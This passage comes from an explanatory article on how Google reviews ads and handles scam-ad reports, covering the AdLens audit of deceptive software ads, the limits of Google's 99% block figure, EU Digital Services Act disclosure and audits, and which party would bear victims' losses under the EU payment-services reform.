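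The malware case is more worrying. The researchers found 42 ads that pointed to the domain linked to TamperedChef and reported one of them. Google took that ad down, but the other 41 kept running.

Google reviews landing pages as well as ads, so one dangerous page should be enough to disapprove every ad that leads to it. Google may have removed the reported ad because of its text without examining the page, or the system that handles reports may not be connected to the systems that look for similar ads. Google hasn't explained, and Roongta said the team had tried hard to reach Google's trust and safety staff about a better way to report such ads but had received no response.

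Roongta wants Google to block by domain. That makes sense for a domain that exists only to spread malware, although the people behind these sites change addresses often, so Google would have to keep updating the list. It wouldn't work for an ad that leads to a large app store, because blocking the domain would also block thousands of honest apps.

Chris Greening, the developer behind atomic14, had a similar experience with the fake iPhone storage alert. Greening says several other people reported the same ad and got the same reply, that it "doesn't go against Google's policies". Gemini flagged the imitation of a system warning and the "Yes" and "No" buttons, which were just part of the image.

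Greening suspects that the reviewers have too much to check, but also mentions the less charitable possibility that Google has little reason to remove an ad that gets a lot of clicks. The case doesn't show which explanation is right. The case also isn't a fair test of Gemini, because Greening showed it only an ad that was already under suspicion, and a model that found fault with every ad would also have passed. Greening could have checked for this by asking Gemini the same question about ten honest ads for storage apps.

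AdLens partly makes up for that weakness because its models also processed many honest ads. It also found ads with almost the same message as Greening's, including one that began "Storage Almost Full", so Greening's ad looks like an example of a common type.

Google says it acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as the year before. ContentGrip's *Google's Gemini is reshaping ad safety as AI-driven scams surge* uses the word "processed" instead. Google processed both of Greening's reports in the sense that it answered them, but answering a report is not the same as acting on it.

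Suppose Google handled 1,000 reports in one year and removed an ad in half of them, and handled 4,000 the next year and removed an ad in a tenth of them. It would have processed four times as many reports but removed 20% fewer ads. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published figure doesn't rule it out. Google could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the share of reports that led to a removal and the share in which a second reviewer reached a different decision.

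User reports are most useful when a different reviewer checks the ad. If the model that approved an ad reviews it again with the same information, it will tend to approve it again. Google could send reported ads to a different model or to a person, which would be affordable because people report only a tiny fraction of the ads they see.

### Beyond software ads

The 3.4% applies only to software and electronics. Ads for flowers or hotels may be deceptive less often, and ads for investments more often.

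*ScamWorld* (2026), a test of how AI shopping assistants cope with fraudulent websites, describes a Google search for a TV on wheels in which the top sponsored product led to a fake shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. The shop had invented trust seals and counters that made the product seem scarce. The paper notes that the real ALDI in Australia doesn't sell such a TV, and that Google's AI Overview, the summary it generates for some searches, included this information.

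So Google had enough information to doubt the ad. But this is one ad, chosen because it was fraudulent, so it can't show how many fake shops appear among Google's product ads.

*Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a paper about ads that imitate news articles, cites two earlier studies of problematic ads on news and misinformation websites. Both found that most of these ads came from Taboola, a company that fills boxes of recommended articles, and very few from Google. This doesn't excuse the fake virus warnings, and the studies didn't cover Google Search or YouTube, but it suggests that Google's review may be stricter than some of its competitors'.

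AdLens could help test this. Roongta says the team can easily adapt it to Meta's and Amazon's ad archives and to subjects such as healthcare and gambling. Running it on the same kind of ad in each archive would allow a comparison of the companies, as long as the archives are equally complete. Otherwise, a company that left more of its ads out of its archive would look better.

### Whether the findings contradict the 99% claim

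Antipov contrasts the study with Google's statement that it stopped more than 99% of violating ads before anyone saw them, and suggests that the rest can still produce millions of impressions. That is true, but most of the ads AdLens found may not belong to that remainder, because Google's figure leaves out ads it never removes. However many ads AdLens finds, it can't contradict the narrower claim that, among the violating ads Google caught, more than 99% were stopped before anyone saw them.

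An audit could refute the broader claim that Google blocks over 99% of all policy-violating ads before they run. AdLens doesn't, because nobody outside Google knows how many deceptive software ads the company stopped.

Suppose that all 3,842 flagged ads broke Google's rules and that there were no others. The catch rate would then depend on the number of similar ads that Google blocked before they ran:

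| Deceptive software ads blocked before running | Share of deceptive ads stopped | Share of ads in the archive that deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 91% | 3.4% |
| 380,000 | 99% | 3.4% |
| 4 million | 99.9% | 3.4% |

All three rows fit what the researchers saw. The middle row is plausible because Google blocked or removed 421.5 million ads for misrepresentation in 2025. The comparison is rough, since that total covers all countries and products and probably includes many copies, while some ads in the archive date from earlier years.

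The last column stays the same because the archive contains only ads that got through. That column matters to someone looking at ads for phone cleaners. Google could stop 99.9% of deceptive ads and still show people many of them if scammers submitted enough.

So the findings are consistent with the 99% claim, but they also show how little we can learn from it about the ads people see. They more directly challenge another part of Google's account, Sharma's description of models that understand what an advertiser intends. A cheap system built largely from Google's smaller models found fake virus warnings that had been running for months, and recognizing a warning about "33 types of viruses" as fake takes little insight into the advertiser's intentions.

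### What a random sample would show

AdLens counts each text once, no matter how many people saw it. To learn how often people encounter deceptive ads, researchers would need to sample impressions, so that an ad's chance of being selected is proportional to how often it was shown.

The two methods can produce very different results. The flagged ads with reported totals averaged about 30,000 impressions each. The table shows what share of all impressions the flagged ads would make up, depending on how many impressions the other ads in the collection had.

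| Average impressions of the other ads | Deceptive share of ads | Deceptive share of impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.4% | 17% |
| 30,000 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 300,000 | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 3.4% | 0.1% |

The researchers might be able to use their data to fill in the correct row for software ads, since the archive also has impression figures for honest ads. If large companies with big budgets dominate the collection, one of the lower rows is more likely. Even 0.1% could mean a lot of deception on a service as large as Google's, though that would be a very different finding from 17%.

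Google could take such a sample from its own records across all subjects. If 1 impression in 1,000 showed a deceptive ad, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the true share at between roughly 0.08% and 0.12%. Checking all 100,000 once, at ten seconds each, would take one person 278 hours, or about seven weeks of work. Experts would then have to recheck the ads that looked bad, because with so few deceptive ads in the sample, even a small rate of false alarms would outnumber them.

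The sample would give the chance that an ad on Google deceives the person who sees it, and repeating it each year would show whether Gemini was reducing that chance. It wouldn't give a catch rate, because an ad that Google blocks before it runs has no impressions to sample. Google could break the result down by subject and country, though rarer kinds of scam would need a larger sample.

Outsiders can partly audit ads by asking volunteers to record the ones they see. ADM+S Centre's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) describes an Australian study of more than 435,000 Facebook ads that 891 people had seen. Popular ads turn up more often in such a collection, so it is weighted by impressions. If 1 in 1,000 of the ads were deceptive, the collection would contain about 435 deceptive ads.

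Volunteers aren't a random sample of the public, however. If scammers target older people who don't take part in research, the study will undercount scams. The recordings are also sensitive. The Australian researchers, who were studying privacy risks rather than fraud, found that AI could infer things like a person's political preferences and employment status from the ads alone.

Comparing how many bad ads appear under different conditions is easier than estimating the total. In *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact*, Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025) studied Adblock Plus, an ad blocker with a setting that lets through ads it considers acceptable. They found 13.6% more problematic ads with this setting on than with no ad blocker. They did not need to know how many bad ads there are on the web, and researchers could compare Google's services or countries in the same way.

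Measuring the catch rate requires submitting ads and seeing what happens to them. In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) had volunteers post 477 ads written by a program during the 2018 American election campaign. They tested how Google and Facebook enforced their rules on political advertising and found systematic errors. Because the researchers had created the ads, they knew how many there were and how the companies should have treated each one, information that an archive of approved ads lacks.

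To test how well Google's review catches scams, an outsider would have to submit fake scam ads, which would break Google's rules and might deceive real people if the ads were approved. Google could run the same test safely by sending realistic scam ads through its own review and keeping any that passed out of the ad auction.

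## What European law makes Google disclose and pay for

Google publishes its Ads Safety Report voluntarily, so it can choose what to count. It has less choice under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines and sets stricter rules for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. For its services above that threshold, such as Google Search and YouTube, Google has to keep a public archive of ads, publish moderation figures every six months and pay for an independent audit every year.

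These rules give outsiders some information that the safety report leaves out, but they don't require Google to prove that it stops over 99% of bad ads.

### What the archive keeps and what it loses

Article 39 of the DSA requires the archive to show each ad's content, the advertiser, who paid for it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached in each EU country. Google must keep the entry for a year after the ad last runs. Google's Ads Transparency Center serves as this archive, and AdLens relied on it.

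The law seems to make a difference to what Google discloses. Google shows targeting and reach only for ads in certain places, and it offers researchers automated access to data on ads shown in the European Economic Area. NetLab UFRJ's *YouTube*, an assessment by a Brazilian research lab, scores YouTube's advertising transparency at 69 in the EU, 53 in the UK and 5 in Brazil. The gap is specific to ads, since YouTube scores 88 in all three places for access to data on ordinary users' videos.

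However, when Google removes an ad for breaking the law or its own policies, the DSA requires it to take the ad's content, advertiser and payer out of the archive. This keeps the archive from displaying scams permanently, but a victim who looks for the advertiser's name may find it gone. This may be one reason Austria's media regulator couldn't find some of the fraudulent ads it had documented.

The dates, targeting and reach stay, and Google has to add the reason for the removal. In principle, researchers could therefore add up how many people each removed ad reached before Google took it down. That would largely answer VAB's objection about missing data, at least for Europe.

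### Error rates and audits

The half-yearly reports cover moderation decisions. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the first half of 2025. The abbreviations stand for very large online search engines and platforms. The DSA's requirements for these reports differ from what Google publishes in its yearly safety summary for the EU:

| | Google's EU safety summary | DSA transparency report |
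|---|---|---|
| Period | One year | Six months |
| Services | All that carry Google's ads | Only the largest, such as Search and YouTube |
| What it counts | Ads and advertiser accounts | All restricted content and accounts, including ads |
| Accuracy of automated tools | No figure | Required for each EU language |
| Complaints and reversed decisions | No figure | Required |

Adding up two half-yearly DSA reports wouldn't give Google's figure of 1.6 billion ads blocked or removed in the EU in 2025, because the safety summary includes ads on other companies' websites and the DSA reports include videos and other content that nobody paid to promote.

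Error rates also depend heavily on how a company measures them. Suppose software blocked all 1.6 billion ads and was wrong about 1% of them, or 16 million. If advertisers successfully appealed 100,000 of those decisions, an error rate based on appeals would be about 0.006%, or 1/160 of the true rate. If experts instead rechecked a random sample of the blocked ads, they would get a figure close to 1%.

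The yearly audits check whether a company has met its duties under the DSA, including those on the archive and the reports. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to the audit for June 2024 to May 2025. The law requires a response only when the auditors' opinion isn't fully positive, so the auditors presumably found something for Google to fix. Google must either follow their recommendations or explain why it won't.

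Audit results are improving across the industry. According to KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026), 79% of the auditors' opinions were positive, up from 72% a year earlier, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. However, a good audit doesn't guarantee that few scams get through, because a company can have a complete archive and publish every required number while still showing many fraudulent ads.

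### Where the Commission's inquiries stand

The DSA also requires the largest services to assess the risks they create, including the spread of illegal content, and to take reasonable measures against them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, directly supervises how these services meet those requirements.

In September 2025 the European Commission asked Google Search and Google Play how they identify and manage the risk of financial scams. Its *Commission requests information under Digital Services Act* (2025) also names Apple's App Store, Microsoft's Bing and Booking.com, but not YouTube, where the fake celebrity ads ran. Such a request is an early step and is not an accusation of lawbreaking.

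Brandstätter (2026) reported in *EU weighs next steps for Apple, Booking, Google, Microsoft over financial scams* that by June 2026 the Commission hadn't decided whether to open formal proceedings against any of these companies. On 21 October it opened a case against Booking.com over fraudulent listings and phishing (European Commission, *Commission to investigate how Booking.com combats scams and fraud*). It doesn't appear to have opened one against Google over scam ads.

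In May 2026, the European consumer organization BEUC and 29 of its members filed a complaint against Google, Meta and TikTok. According to BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers*, consumer groups in 13 countries reported 893 ads to the three companies between December 2025 and March 2026. Google removed 60% of the ads reported to it and TikTok removed 21%, while Meta rejected nearly 43% of the reports it received.

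Google did better here than in the AdLens test, where it rejected most of the reports. The consumer groups were reporting financial scams, which may break Google's rules more clearly than an app's exaggerated promises. Some of the 40% of ads that Google didn't remove may also have been gone before it could review them, as TikTok said of 37% of the ads reported to it. Still, BEUC considers all of these ads fraudulent, and more people can fall for any that stay up after a report.

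The Commission's case against Meta is the best indication of what it might demand from Google. On 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect people from scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission objected that Meta hadn't properly assessed known tactics, such as AI-generated videos in which public figures seem to have made money from an investment, and that it lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk.

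The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, train its human reviewers properly, share warning signs with banks and make it easy for people to report suspected scam ads in bulk. Google already verifies the advertisers behind most of the ads people see, so it would probably do well on verification. It looks weaker on reporting, since when the AdLens researchers reported one malware ad, 41 others for the same domain kept running.

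Meta can still defend itself, but if the Commission confirms its preliminary findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. The case began in April 2024, and the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach those findings. At that pace, a case against Google that opened in January 2027 would reach the same stage in the second half of 2029.

### Checking who sells financial services

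A fine goes to the authorities, while a separate law, the Payment Services Regulation, deals with victims' losses. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed on it in November 2025, and a parliamentary committee approved the deal in May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

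The Council, which represents the governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. A few days later, Berryman (2026) explained in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament still had to hold its second reading, so none of this was law yet. The chair of the parliamentary committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the Council's text without changes.

The agreed text, which the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026, includes a new check on financial advertisers. Before a company can advertise loans, insurance or investments on one of the largest services, it will have to provide evidence that the seller has a license, such as an authorization number. Google will have to make its "best efforts" to assess whether this information is reliable and complete, as long as automated tools can do so at a proportionate cost. It could look up the number in the public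 registers of the EU's financial supervisors.

This should stop a fraudster who invents an investment firm and has no number to give, but one who copies a real bank's number is harder to stop, because the register will show a valid license. Google would also have to check whether the advertiser represents that bank, which Google's identity verification might reveal.

The check could also miss ads that don't look financial. A fake news story about a celebrity's secret to wealth might lead to a fraudulent trading site, but Google would ask for a license only if it realized the ad was for investments. The text doesn't require Google to monitor everything its advertisers offer, and it makes advertisers responsible for the accuracy of what they submit.

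### Who would bear a €10,000 loss

Suppose that a retired teacher in Lisbon clicks a scam ad on Google and loses €10,000. Under the new rules, who bears the loss depends on how the money left her account:

| What happens after the click | Who bears the loss at first | Can her bank seek the money from Google? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals her login details on a fake bank page and makes the payment | Her bank | Yes, if Google knew about the ad and left it up |
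| A caller posing as her bank persuades her to make the payment | Her bank | Yes, on the same condition |
| She pays a fake investment firm, and her bank failed to monitor the payment for fraud | Her bank | Yes, on the same condition |
| She pays a fake investment firm, and the banks did everything required of them | She does | No, because her bank has refunded nothing |

In the first case, the payment counts as unauthorized because the thief made it without her consent. Her bank could still refuse a refund if she had been grossly negligent. The text's example is keeping a card's security details beside the card where others can easily find them. It also matters how sophisticated the fraud was and whether the bank gave her a clear and specific warning.

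In the third case, if the fraudster's bank was the one that failed to monitor the payment, it would have to reimburse the teacher's bank.

The last row is the most worrying because it covers a typical fake celebrity investment ad. The teacher agreed to the payment and nobody pretended to be her bank, so the refund rules may not help her. She could still try to sue Google under national law, but that would be slow and expensive for one person.

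According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the agreement makes platforms liable to banks that have refunded victims if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. That liability also depends on the DSA and national law. The DSA generally protects companies from liability for content they store for others, unless they learn that it is illegal and don't quickly remove it. For damages, it is enough that a company knew facts from which "a diligent economic operator should have identified the illegality". The bank would still have to bring its claim under national law, so the same ad could lead to different results in Portugal and Poland.

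Suppose the ad starts running on Monday and the teacher clicks it on Tuesday. If nobody has reported it by then, Google probably doesn't owe her bank anything. The bank has a much stronger case if someone reported the ad on Monday with a clear explanation and Google replied that the ad followed its rules.

The courts would probably have to decide whether a report about one ad also makes Google responsible for its copies. A bank could argue that once Google knew about the malware domain in the AdLens study, a diligent company would have found the other 41 ads that led there. Google could answer that it has no general duty to search for illegal content, a principle the agreed text repeats.

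Liability would give Google a reason to handle reports more carefully. Suppose 1 report in 1,000 concerns an ad that will cost a bank €10,000 if Google wrongly leaves it up. Careful review would save Google an average of up to €10 per report, which would easily pay for a few minutes of a trained reviewer's time.

It could also make Google too cautious. If a rival reports the boot shop's ad as a scam, removing the ad costs Google a little revenue, while leaving it up might expose Google to a claim. Platforms can reasonably object that they can't always tell honest advertisers from fraudulent ones, and that banks are better placed to notice unusual payments. Google says it welcomes the DSA's broad goals and has devoted significant resources to meeting its requirements.

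The banks argue that they would be refunding losses that began with an ad someone else approved and earned money from. Making platforms share the cost only after they have ignored a warning seems a fair compromise, since it doesn't punish Google for failing to recognize a scam nobody had reported. BEUC also wants regulators to act. It had asked the Commission to speed up its case against Meta, and in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, it welcomed the preliminary finding as confirmation of its complaints.
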